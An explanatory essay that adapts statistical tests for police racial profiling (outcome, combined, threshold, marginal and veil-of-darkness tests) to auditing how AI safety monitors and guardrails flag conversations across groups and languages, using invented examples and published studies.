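Engel (2008) goes further in *Critique of the "Outcome Test" in Racial Profiling Research*, arguing that police data cannot show why an officer searched someone, whatever the search found. On this view, hit rates can show that a disparity exists but not that officers are bigoted. Persico and Todd defend the test in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*. They show that it still works if officers differ in their prejudices and search costs, and if drivers differ in what they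 gain and lose from crime. This answers the complaint that the original model treated people as too alike, but it doesn't help if some drivers cannot be deterred.

### Do people who misuse AI respond in this way?

Much of the harm recorded in AI logs doesn't involve anyone who could respond to monitoring. When an assistant gives dangerous advice to someone in distress, the user isn't weighing a benefit against the chance of being flagged. In such cases nothing pushes the risks of different conversations towards a common level, so the model behind the hit-rate test is no reason to trust the comparison.

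Deliberate misuse, such as writing scam messages with a chatbot, is closer to drug carrying. But scammers who are caught may lose little more than an account. If a successful scam is worth ten times what they lose from a ban, the provider has to catch 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or 91%, of attempts to deter them. Unlike a patrol, a monitor can check every conversation, but it won't recognise every scam. If it can recognise only 75% of them, it won't deter these scammers, who are then like Dharmapala and Ross's undeterred drivers.

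Scammers can also reword their requests. The nearest police equivalent is Persico and Todd's extension of their model to drivers who change some of their characteristics to attract less attention. In an AI log, successful rewording keeps the harmful conversation out of the flagged cases, so comparing hit rates can't detect it. Officers in the model also keep switching to whichever drivers are most likely to have drugs, whereas a classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't switch until somebody retrains it.

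Many monitors give each conversation a risk score, which lets a provider check whether the model holds. If misusers had adjusted fully, reviewers would confirm harm equally often in high-scoring conversations and in those just above the threshold. For A, they confirm it in 60% of high-scoring conversations and 20% of those just above the threshold. Misusers therefore haven't adjusted fully, so the difference between A's and B's hit rates remains ambiguous.

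### Combining the two tests

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, use hit rates without assuming that offenders adjust. Their robust outcome test indicates a lower search threshold for one group only if officers search its members more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. If the search rate and the hit rate are both higher for the same group, the result is inconclusive.

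The reasoning starts from R, the probability that a person has contraband, given everything the officer can see. Officers search members of group 1 when R is at least t₁, and members of group 0 when R is at least t₀. The theorem, written here for searches, is that if

- the search rate is higher for group 1 than for group 0, and
- the hit rate is lower for group 1 than for group 0,

then t₁ is lower than t₀.

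This holds under a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. As R rises from the least to the most suspicious level, group 1's share of the people at each level must either never fall or never rise.

When the condition holds, one group is riskier than the other all the way up the scale. At any shared threshold, a larger proportion of the riskier group is above the line, and the members above it have a higher average risk. The proof then needs only two cases:

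- If group 1 is riskier, an equal or higher threshold would give it a hit rate at least as high as group 0's. Its hit rate is lower, so its threshold must be lower.
- If group 1 is less risky, an equal or higher threshold would give it a search rate no higher than group 0's. Its search rate is higher, so its threshold must be lower.

The analyst doesn't have to know which case applies. Officers don't need to follow a strict cut-off either, because Gaebler and Goel's more general version of the theorem allows the chance of a search to rise gradually with R, as long as officers are similarly sensitive to risk in both groups.

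### How well the combined test works

Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data about loan defaults, reoffending by defendants, contraband in pedestrian stops, and law students' bar exam results. It held approximately in all four, for comparisons of white people with both Black and Hispanic people. The check is limited because they had to estimate risk from incomplete information. For example, they could observe repayment only for people who had received loans.

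They simulated decisions using those four estimated risk distributions. They set the threshold for each group, trying combinations across the whole range, so they knew whether a double standard existed and whom it harmed. When the combined test gave a conclusive result, it was almost always right. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, and sometimes indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-makers favoured.

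The tradeoff for this reliability is that many results are inconclusive, especially when the groups' underlying risks are far apart. In the simulated law school admissions, where that gap was largest, only severe discrimination produced a conclusive result.

Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. It indicated a lower search threshold for Black people in 33 agencies and for Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test, by contrast, indicated discrimination against white people in about a third of the agencies.

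Infra-marginality could explain that odd result. In most of the inconclusive cases, officers searched white people less often and found contraband less often when they did. A single search threshold would produce this pattern if the white people they stopped were less likely to be carrying contraband, which Gaebler and Goel think is probable.

Gaebler and Goel also argue that widespread discrimination against white people would contradict a large body of earlier research. The theorem is a better reason to prefer the combined test, because some of that research itself relied on outcome tests. But they couldn't check the theorem's condition in California, because officers there recorded many details only when they carried out a search. Gaebler and Goel relied instead on similar data from pedestrian stops.

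Comparing hit rates was originally attractive partly because it needed no denominator, but this test needs one to calculate a search rate. For searches, the denominator is the number of people stopped, which police already record. Applying the test to stops would require the number of people police could have stopped, which brings back the benchmark problem. The California results therefore concern only what officers did after stopping someone.

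### The combined test on A and B

An AI provider can count its conversations, so it has the denominator. The table adds two hypothetical steps that lower the threshold of B's monitor. At each step the monitor flags 600 more conversations, which have a 10% risk at the first step and a 5% risk at the second. A's threshold stays at 20%.

| | A at 20% | B at 20% | B at 10% | B at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
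| Flagged | 4,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Confirmed harmful | 1,200 | 480 | 540 | 570 |
| Flag rate per 10,000 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 40% | 30% | 24% |
| Outcome test: who has the lower threshold? | | A | Neither | B |
| Combined test | | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | B |
| Harm rate per 10,000 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With equal thresholds, B has both the higher flag rate and the higher hit rate, so the combined test is correctly inconclusive, while the ordinary test wrongly identifies A as having the lower threshold. Both tests miss the difference when B's threshold drops to 10%. The combined test detects it only when B's threshold drops to 5%, a quarter of A's.

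The condition holds here if the assistants have the same proportions of conversations at 20%, 10% and 5% risk and differ only in how many are blatant. B has 3 blatant conversations per 10,000 and A has 1, which accounts for the entire difference in their harm rates.

Even a correct verdict is about the monitor, not the assistant. The verdict changes with the monitor's threshold, although B's harm rate is the same in all three columns.

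### When harm is easier to recognise in one group

The combined test can give a wrong result if one group is easier to judge than the other. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank requires a 50% chance of repayment from everyone, but loan officers can more easily tell good applicants from bad ones in one group. The bank lends to 38% of that group and 50% of the other, with repayment rates of 67% and 62%. Because the first group has a lower lending rate and a higher repayment rate, the test wrongly indicates discrimination against it.

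AI monitors are especially likely to have this problem, because many work better in some languages than in others. In an invented log, 1,000 English and 1,000 Spanish conversations are about the same sensitive topic, and 200 in each language are harmful. The monitor flags any conversation with an estimated risk of 20% or more. It can separate the risky English conversations from the fairly safe ones, but it can't do this for the Spanish ones.

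| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Risk as judged by the monitor | 300 at 60%, 700 at about 3% | 1,000 at 20% |
| Flagged | 300 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed harmful | 180 | 200 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 20% |
| Harmless but flagged | 120 | 800 |
| Harmful but missed | 20 | 0 |

Spanish has the higher flag rate and the lower hit rate, so the test indicates a lower threshold for Spanish. If the provider raised the Spanish threshold to 25%, the monitor would stop flagging these Spanish conversations and miss all 200 harmful ones. The provider instead needs a monitor that is more accurate in Spanish.

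The test has still detected something unfair, since Spanish speakers have more than six times as many harmless conversations flagged. When the condition fails, Gaebler and Goel suggest asking whether the decision-maker is ignoring useful information. US lenders did this when they disregarded signs of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities. A provider that trained its monitor almost entirely on English could produce a similar inequality without intending to.

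Ayres describes a related problem called subgroup validity, in which a cue is good evidence for one group but not for another. An officer who relies on the cue for everyone will have a lower hit rate in the group where it means little. Slurs are an example in AI moderation, because members of the groups they target sometimes use them among themselves without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how AI models moderate such reclaimed slurs, found that the models' agreement with human judgement was close to chance and often below it. The models also differed substantially from one another, and those built for moderation weren't consistently better than general-purpose ones. A monitor that treats every slur as abuse will therefore raise many false alarms in communities that have reclaimed the word. Comparing hit rates can't show whether a group's lower rate comes from a lower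 threshold or a misleading cue.

A uniform cut-off on the monitor's score doesn't guarantee a uniform threshold either. A score of 0.8 might correspond to a 20% chance of harm in English but only 10% in Spanish. Gaebler and Goel define the threshold by the actual probability of harm, so they would count this as a double standard even if nobody intended it. Their test can detect such a difference but can't identify its cause.

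Analysts can also hide a double standard by controlling for too much. Suppose a provider sets a lower threshold for flagging in its free app than in its paid one, and most Spanish speakers use the free app. Comparing language groups within each app would show equal treatment, even though the provider flags Spanish speakers as a whole on weaker suspicion. Gaebler and Goel describe a police version, in which officers apply a lower threshold in minority neighbourhoods but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike.

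Reviewers can also distort the comparison, because deciding whether a conversation was harmful takes more judgement than deciding whether a search found drugs. If reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful conversations flagged in English but only 60% of those flagged in Spanish, a true hit rate of 30% in both languages will appear as 27% in English and 18% in Spanish.

Gaebler and Goel recommend the combined test mainly for limited data. A provider with good risk estimates for every conversation may have better options. Other methods estimate the thresholds or examine cases close to them, but they need stronger assumptions or more detailed records.

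### Flag rates without hit rates

Audits of AI moderation sometimes compare only how often a monitor flags different groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic safety benchmark. All three are guardrails, models that check what users type and what an AI system writes. The study ran them on English sentences from a public archive of web pages and compared flag rates according to whom each sentence mentioned.

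They also tested four filters that developers use to clean training data. One, labelled "sexual word list" below, flags any sentence that contains a listed sexual term.

| Sentences mentioning | Sexual word list | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47% | 19% | 31% | 42% |
| Women | 61% | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| Cisgender people | 49% | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Transgender people | 77% | 38% | 48% | 68% |
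| Western Europe | 46% | 7% | 27% | 38% |
| Central America | 99% | 96% | 66% | 99% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the guardrails over-flag mentions of women, transgender people and Central Americans. The differences are large and appear in all three guardrails. But the flagging rates come only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they aren't the rates for ordinary text. Almost every Central American sentence in the set contains a word from the sexual list, so the guardrails may be reacting to sexual content more than to the region. Web pages that mention Central America without any listed word are largely absent from the comparison.

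Whether the extra flags were excessive also depends on how many were justified. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 9%. The rate for all flagged sentences could differ, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. The students also used a different criterion from the guardrails. They decided whether to remove a document by weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it.

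The published verdicts aren't broken down by group, so nobody can apply the outcome test or the combined test to them. Qwen3Guard flagged 565 of every 1,000 sentences about women and 421 of every 1,000 about men. If the hit rate was lower for women, the combined test would indicate a lower threshold for flagging sentences about women. If it was higher, the result would be inconclusive, and the gap in flag rates might reflect what web pages say about women.

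The audit gives fairly good evidence that sentences about women in this set are mistakenly flagged more often than sentences about men, but not that the guardrail applies a lower threshold to sentences about women. Even if every flag on sentences about men was a mistake, more than a quarter of the flags on sentences about women would have to be correct for their rate of mistaken flags per sentence to be no higher. That seems unlikely if the overall hit rate is anywhere near 9%.

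Finding out about the threshold would take more human judgements, broken down by group. If the true hit rates were 8% in one group and 12% in the other, reviewers would have to judge nearly 900 flagged sentences from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

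## Estimating the threshold and the harm at the margin

An analyst can estimate the threshold with a statistical model, or look for a way to isolate the cases close to it, instead of inferring it from average hit rates.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues built such a model, which they call the threshold test. It needs three counts for each racial group in each police department: stops, searches and hits. From these it estimates two things that nobody recorded, the group's risk distribution and the threshold at which officers search its members. The model describes a stop in three steps:

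1. The officer judges the probability that the driver is carrying contraband. The model treats this probability as a random draw from the risk distribution of the drivers of that race whom the department stops.
2. The officer searches if the probability is at or above the department's threshold for that race.
3. The search finds contraband with exactly that probability.

The risk distribution is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, its average and its spread. Together with a threshold, it implies both of the rates in the police records:

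search rate = share of the distribution at or above the threshold

hit rate = average risk within that share

To fit the model, the analyst uses software to find averages, spreads and thresholds that imply rates matching the recorded ones. The software draws thousands of plausible combinations, which gives a range for each threshold as well as a best estimate. The analyst doesn't need to know what made an officer suspicious, because the spread of the risk distribution covers every cue the officer might have used.

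Each group in each department has three unknowns (average, spread and threshold) but only two recorded rates. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers would produce these figures. So would thresholds of 30% and 25%, if risk is more spread out among blue drivers because officers can more easily tell which of them are carrying contraband. The figures are therefore compatible with discrimination against either group. Gaebler and Goel's combined test would give the wrong answer in the second case, which violates the test's condition.

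To get a single answer, Simoiu and colleagues assumed that race and department have separate effects on average risk, which add together on a logarithmic scale. They treated the spread of risk in the same way. If Black drivers in one city have 1.2 times the odds of carrying contraband as white drivers, the model assumes the same ratio in every other city. Thresholds can still differ freely. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this assumption reduces the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 recorded rates. The model also moves the estimates for departments with few stops towards the average for all departments.

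The estimated thresholds therefore depend partly on the assumption. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), two of whom had helped create the test, list this as a notable limitation in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*.

### Results in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops that the state's 100 largest local police departments made between 2009 and 2014.

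| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers are only three percentage points apart, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is about half the 15% estimated for white drivers. Even the top of the likely range for Black drivers (3% to 10%) is well below 15%. The outcome test also suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, but their estimated threshold is close to that for white drivers.

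The tests differ more within departments. In 42 of the 100, search rates and hit rates supported opposite conclusions about discrimination against Black drivers, while the threshold test found a lower threshold for them in nearly every department. In Raleigh, for example, police searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against white drivers, and the combined test would be inconclusive. The threshold test put the thresholds at 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Black drivers could have both a lower threshold and a higher hit rate because the test estimated that the share of drivers with more than a 20% chance of carrying contraband was four times as large among Black drivers as among white drivers.

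Some evidence from outside the model supports that explanation. In Raleigh, stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search because the officer had seen suspected contraband, and 52% of those searches succeeded.

One of several checks compared the model's predictions with the real rates. Its search rates were typically within 0.1 percentage points and its hit rates within 2.9. This fit gives some support to the added assumption, because a model with 606 unknowns can't automatically reproduce 800 rates. But the support is limited, since the example of the red and blue drivers shows that opposite answers can fit equally well.

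As a placebo test, Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season. The model found only small differences in thresholds, as it should. They also simulated officers whose thresholds varied at random from one stop to the next, and the racial gap remained. It also remained when they split the real data by year, time of day, age and gender.

The size of the thresholds is less stable than the direction of the gap. Counting only searches that legally required probable cause, a stricter standard of evidence, raised the thresholds to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. None of these checks could account for the type of crime, because the records don't include what officers suspected. If officers search on weaker suspicion for cocaine than for marijuana, and more often suspect one group of carrying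 cocaine, the model will estimate a lower threshold for that group.

### Calibrating a monitor's score

The provider of an AI system doesn't need this model to find the threshold of an automated monitor. The provider can log each conversation's score and the cut-off in force at the time, then plot the share of conversations that reviewers confirm as harmful at each score. A score is calibrated if it equals that share, so that reviewers confirm harm in 20% of the conversations that score 0.2. Raw scores often aren't calibrated, but the plot shows what share each one corresponds to.

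In an invented log, a monitor flags every conversation that scores 0.80 or more.

| Score | Confirmed harmful, English | Confirmed harmful, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80–0.84 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.85–0.89 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.90–1.00 | 60% | 50% |

The cut-off is the same in both languages, but the threshold is about 20% in English and 10% in Spanish. Raising the Spanish cut-off to 0.85 would make the thresholds roughly equal. The provider would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it reviewed about 200 conversations per language, all just above the cut-off.

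Scores from different monitors need the same treatment, because a score of 0.80 from assistant A's monitor may indicate a quite different risk from a score of 0.80 from B's. The provider should also redraw the plot whenever it updates an assistant, since the new version may cause harm in conversations that the old monitor rates as harmless.

The plot is only as accurate as the reviewers' judgements, and reviewers may miss more harm in one language than in another. It also stops at the cut-off unless somebody reviews conversations the monitor didn't flag.

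An outsider who has only counts is in the same position as the police analyst. B's 1,200 flags and 480 confirmed cases could come from very different thresholds:

| Risk of B's flagged conversations | Confirmed harmful | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 at 40% | 480 | 40% |
| 600 at 60% and 600 at 20% | 360 + 120 = 480 | 20% |
| 600 at 70% and 600 at 10% | 420 + 60 = 480 | 10% |

The outsider could try the threshold test if the provider published flags and hits by language and product, with languages in place of races and products in place of departments. Two languages and two products would give only 8 rates, too few to estimate 10 unknowns. Three languages and five products would give just enough, with 30 rates for 29 unknowns. But the outsider would have to assume that Spanish conversations differ from English ones in the same way in a coding tool as in a companion app, which is hard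 to believe.

### Risk-adjusted regression

When an AI system approves loans or removes posts, the analyst wants to know whether it treats similar cases alike. The usual method is a regression that compares decision rates between groups while holding other recorded factors constant. The result depends on which factors the analyst includes.

Controlling for too little causes omitted-variable bias. If a bank considers payment history and the analyst has no record of it, a justified difference in lending can look like discrimination. Controlling for too much causes what Ayres called included-variable bias. The classic example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded most Black employees, although a diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A regression that controlled for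 diplomas would reduce or remove the estimated racial gap, because it would treat the unjustified requirement as a legitimate reason to deny promotion.

An AI moderator can create the same problem. Suppose 5% of posts are harmful whether or not they contain a certain slang word, but the moderator removes 50% of the posts with the word and 10% of the others.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with the word | 400 | 100 |
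| Posts without it | 600 | 900 |
| Removals with the word | 200 | 50 |
| Removals without it | 60 | 90 |
| Removal rate | 26% | 14% |

An analyst who controls for the word will find no disparity, because the moderator treats the two groups alike, both for posts with the word and for posts without it. Yet group 1 loses nearly twice as many posts for a reason unrelated to harm. If the word did predict harm, leaving it out of the analysis would cause the opposite error, because a difference explained by harm would look like bias.

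Jung and colleagues avoid the choice by controlling only for risk. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Use the cases with known outcomes to fit a model that predicts the outcome from everything on record.
2. Apply the model to every case and compare decision rates between groups at the same predicted risk.
3. Calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

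A diploma or a slang word then counts only as far as it predicts the outcome.

The method was tested on 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Police may frisk someone they have stopped if they think the person has a weapon, so the relevant risk is the probability of finding one. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to those for a white pedestrian.

| What the analyst controls for | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
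|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Everything officers recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for every recorded variable hides most of the disparity, partly because those variables include reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but barely predict whether someone has a weapon. Controlling for risk makes the disparity larger than in the raw figures, because the white pedestrians police stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, against 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians). The disparity also remained when Jung and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor that could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They chose that limit after a simulation in which they deleted 20 of the officers' recorded reasons for stops.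 A hidden factor of that strength was more than enough to account for the resulting error.

In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel applied the method to about 1.5 million stops that 50 California agencies made in 2022. Where officers had a choice, they searched 20% of the Black people, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people they stopped, and found contraband in 32%, 29% and 34% of those searches. Most of the ten largest agencies searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with a similar estimated risk. At most of the ten, a simple points system for deciding whom to search would have found as much contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities.

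The weak point is the estimated risk of people who weren't searched. California officers usually recorded signs such as "evidence of a crime" only when they searched someone, so Grossman and colleagues assumed that these signs were absent in all other stops. They left out seven large agencies whose data didn't allow accurate risk estimates. For several of the remaining agencies, the result would hold even if the analysis had missed a factor about as important as the offence that prompted the stop. The researchers call their findings suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right.

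An AI decision-maker removes much of this uncertainty because its log can contain every input it used, whereas an officer may act on an unrecorded hunch. But if a lending model consistently rejects everyone below a certain score, nobody finds out how many of them would have repaid. Police officers are inconsistent enough to search some low-risk people, so the analyst sees outcomes across the whole range of risk. A lender could get similar data by approving a few rejected applicants at random. Moderation is easier to study because a reviewer can read a post whether or not the AI system removed it.

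### Extra hits and extra flags

A provider can also measure what happens near the threshold by moving it. It might send each conversation at random to one of two versions of the monitor, one that flags conversations with at least a 60% risk of harm and one that flags them from 20%. Random assignment makes the two sets of conversations alike on average, so the cut-off accounts for any systematic difference in flags and hits. The provider can then calculate

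marginal hit rate = extra hits ÷ extra flags

Scaled up to all of the traffic, the results for A and B would be:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at a 60% cut-off | 1,000 | 600 |
| Flags at a 20% cut-off | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Extra flags | 3,000 | 600 |
| Extra hits | 600 | 120 |
| Marginal hit rate | 20% | 20% |
| Average hit rate at the 20% cut-off | 30% | 40% |

The marginal hit rates correctly show that the monitors have the same threshold, while the average hit rates suggest that their thresholds differ. The marginal hit rates also show that reviewers have to read five extra conversations to find each extra harmful one.

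The example works because all the extra flags have a risk of 20%. In a real log, their risks would lie anywhere between 20% and 60%, and infra-marginality would return. If 600 of A's extra flags and 300 of B's had a risk of 50%, the marginal hit rates would be 26% and 35%, even though the thresholds were still equal. Lowering the cut-off only from 25% to 20% would largely solve this, but it would produce fewer extra flags and therefore a less precise estimate.

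A provider whose monitor gives scores can get the same information by looking up the conversations that score between the two cut-offs. Random assignment is more useful when people decide without giving a score, for example when reviewers choose which accounts to ban. If the provider assigns accounts to reviewers at random, it can compare strict reviewers with lenient ones instead of comparing two cut-offs.

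This requires the stricter reviewer to ban everyone the lenient one would ban, and some others. Suppose one reviewer bans 100 accounts and another bans 120 from an equivalent set. The second bans 40 accounts that the first would spare, 8 of them harmful, and spares 20 that the first would ban, 12 of them harmful. The second therefore has 20 more bans but 4 fewer hits, so the marginal hit rate is −20%, which is impossible. A cut-off on a single score can't cause this problem, because every conversation above 60% is also above 20%.

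### Borderline cases in bail courts

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) used differences in how often judges release defendants to study who waits for trial in jail. Courts in Miami and Philadelphia assign bail cases to judges almost at random. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 white and 100 Black defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
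| Stricter judge releases | 60 | 60 |
| More lenient judge releases | 70 | 70 |
| Extra releases | 10 | 10 |
| Extra cases of misconduct | 3 | 2 |
| Misconduct rate at the margin | 30% | 20% |

Misconduct here means breaking the conditions of release, for instance by committing another crime. The judges in the example take larger risks with white defendants, so they hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. Arnold and colleagues found evidence of bias against Black defendants in both cities, and the bias was substantially greater among inexperienced and part-time judges. They also found suggestive evidence that the bias came from inaccurate stereotypes that exaggerate the danger of releasing Black defendants.

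Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, object that even perfect knowledge of borderline cases may not reveal whether a judge is biased. A judge releases defendants whose expected misconduct is within the judge's tolerance, which may depend on more than race. Suppose a judge accepts a 30% risk from defendants with jobs, who have more to lose in jail, and a 20% risk from defendants without jobs, whatever their race. If the borderline white defendants mostly have jobs and the borderline Black defendants mostly don't, misconduct at the margin will be higher for white defendants, and the test will indicate racial bias even though the judge ignores race. This can happen even if the two groups have the same employment rate, because a defendant's risk also affects who is a borderline case.

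The test is valid if a judge's tolerance depends only on race and on factors the analyst can control for. Canay and colleagues suggest a check that can rule this condition out but can't prove it. If the condition holds, judges who release more people should have riskier borderline defendants.

In *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang reply that their critics use a different and overly narrow definition of bias. The formal definition in their own 2018 article compared white and Black defendants whose other characteristics were the same. In *Correction Appendix to “Racial Bias in Bail Decisions”* (2020), they concede that this definition was "insufficiently precise" and replace it with a comparison of borderline defendants, who may differ in other ways.

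Arnold and colleagues defend the broader definition with an example of two zip codes that are unrelated to risk. Nearly all defendants from one are Black, and nearly all from the other are white. A judge who dislikes Black people sets a stricter standard for everyone from the mostly Black zip code. Comparing defendants within each zip code would find no bias, the same mistake as controlling for diplomas at Duke Power. They also object that under their critics' definition, a judge who is biased against most Black defendants but treats a few fairly wouldn't count as biased.

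Canay and colleagues addressed the second complaint in their 2022 revision, with a definition of bias that includes judges who are biased against only some defendants. But they point out that this definition makes the test automatically valid, because it defines bias as the difference the test measures. The definition would also classify the judge who considers jobs but ignores race as biased.

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, makes the more limited claim that the test can show a judge isn't simply ranking defendants by an accurate prediction of misconduct. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute adds that the cause may be mistaken beliefs rather than prejudice. This is the most defensible reading, since the judge who considers jobs and the judge who uses zip codes can produce the same gap for different reasons.

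For a provider studying its reviewers, motive usually matters less than whether bans follow the risk of harm. But the objection about varying tolerance still applies, because a sensible reviewer needs less suspicion to ban an account over biological weapons than over insults. If A's borderline cases mostly concern weapons and B's mostly concern insults, the marginal hit rates will differ even under a single reasonable policy. The provider can compare cases within each type of harm because it knows its own policy and can record the type, whereas researchers who study judges can't see most of what affects a judge's tolerance.

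### Comparing people who would behave alike

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used the random assignment of judges in New York City to compare release rates for white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They found that about two thirds of the overall gap in release rates remains in this comparison. This measures unequal results whatever their cause, but their further analysis found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, meaning the use of race to predict risk.

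The calculation requires the average misconduct risk of all defendants, including those whom judges kept in jail. The researchers estimated it by comparing misconduct rates among defendants released by strict and lenient judges, then extending the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, adapts this approach to an algorithm that makes bail recommendations.

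Grossman and colleagues argue that the measure can indicate discrimination even when a judge applies the same standard to everyone. In their example, a judge releases every defendant with a 10% risk of misconduct and detains every defendant with a 40% risk.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, all free | 70 | 60 |
| High risk, all in jail | 30 | 40 |
| Would behave well if free | 81 | 78 |
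| Share of these who are free | 78% | 69% |
| Would misbehave if free | 19 | 22 |
| Share of these who are free | 37% | 27% |

Among people who would behave alike, group 2 is less likely to be free, and the measure shows a disparity of about 9 percentage points. The judge could reduce this disparity only by jailing some low-risk people or releasing some high-risk ones. Whether it counts as discrimination depends on whether people who would have behaved well can fairly complain about being jailed because they looked risky. The choice of measure made little difference in most of the California agencies, probably because the groups' risk distributions were similar. One exception was Fairfield, where the distributions differed markedly and risk-adjusted regression suggested an unjustified disparity for Hispanic drivers, but the other measure didn't.

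An AI provider could, in principle, get the total number of harmful conversations by extending the pattern to someone who flags everything. For bail, the pattern can need little extending if the most lenient judges already release most defendants. But A's monitor flags only 4 conversations in every 10,000. Even if the provider doubled that number in an experiment, it would have to guess the pattern across the other 99.92% of conversations, so this method can't produce a credible harm rate for A.

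## Comparisons that need no outside denominator: darkness, peers and accumulating reports

An analyst can use police records as their own benchmark by comparing stops in daylight with stops after dark, or one officer's stops with those of similar colleagues. Neither comparison requires a count of the drivers on the road. A related test for complaints from the public requires information about what kinds of people use a system, but not how many there are.

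### Stops before and after dark

Officers find it harder to see a driver's race after dark. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) based their "veil of darkness" test on this in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops*. If officers single out Black drivers, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than after dark.

Different people are on the road at noon and at midnight, so the test compares stops at the same clock time. At 6:30 pm it is light in summer and dark in winter, but many people are driving home from work in both seasons. In Oakland, California, the usable period ran from 5:19 to 9:06 pm. Grogger and Ridgeway left out the half-hour or so after sunset, when it is neither fully light nor fully dark.

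The result is an odds ratio:

K = (Black ÷ non-Black drivers stopped in daylight) ÷ (Black ÷ non-Black drivers stopped after dark)

A K above 1 suggests that officers single out Black drivers. Bayes' rule shows why the test needs no outside count:

Black ÷ non-Black drivers stopped = (Black ÷ non-Black drivers at risk) × (Black stop rate ÷ non-Black stop rate)

Drivers are at risk of being stopped if they commit an offence where police can see them. If the racial mix of these drivers is the same in daylight and darkness, it cancels out of K. K then measures only the change in how readily officers stop Black drivers relative to others.

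The test can also work when records are missing. Independent monitors estimated that Oakland officers at first failed to report as many as 70% of their stops. Such underreporting doesn't bias K if officers report the same share of each race's stops in light and dark, even if that share differs between races.

| Oakland stops, June–December 2003 | Black share in daylight | Black share after dark | K |
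|---|---|---|---|
| All hours | 49% | 65% | 0.52 |
| 5:19–9:06 pm | 52% | 57% | 0.83 |
| 5:19–9:06 pm, adjusted for clock time | – | – | 0.90 |

Most of the apparent difference between day and night disappears when the comparison is limited to the same clock hours. The adjusted K is below 1, so it provides no evidence that officers singled out Black drivers, although an earlier comparison had found that 56% of stopped drivers were Black in a city where 35% of residents were. But the evening sample included only 392 daylight stops, and the 95% range for K runs from about 0.68 to 1.18, so the test could have missed some profiling.

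In *Assessing Racial Profiling More Credibly*, Ridgeway and Riley (2004) reached a similar result from the same records, using the hour before and the hour after sunset. Black drivers made up 50% of daylight stops and 54% of stops after dark. They also found that officers finished 47% of their stops of Black drivers within ten minutes, compared with 53% of similar stops of other drivers. The darkness test would not detect this difference because it covers only the decision to stop someone.

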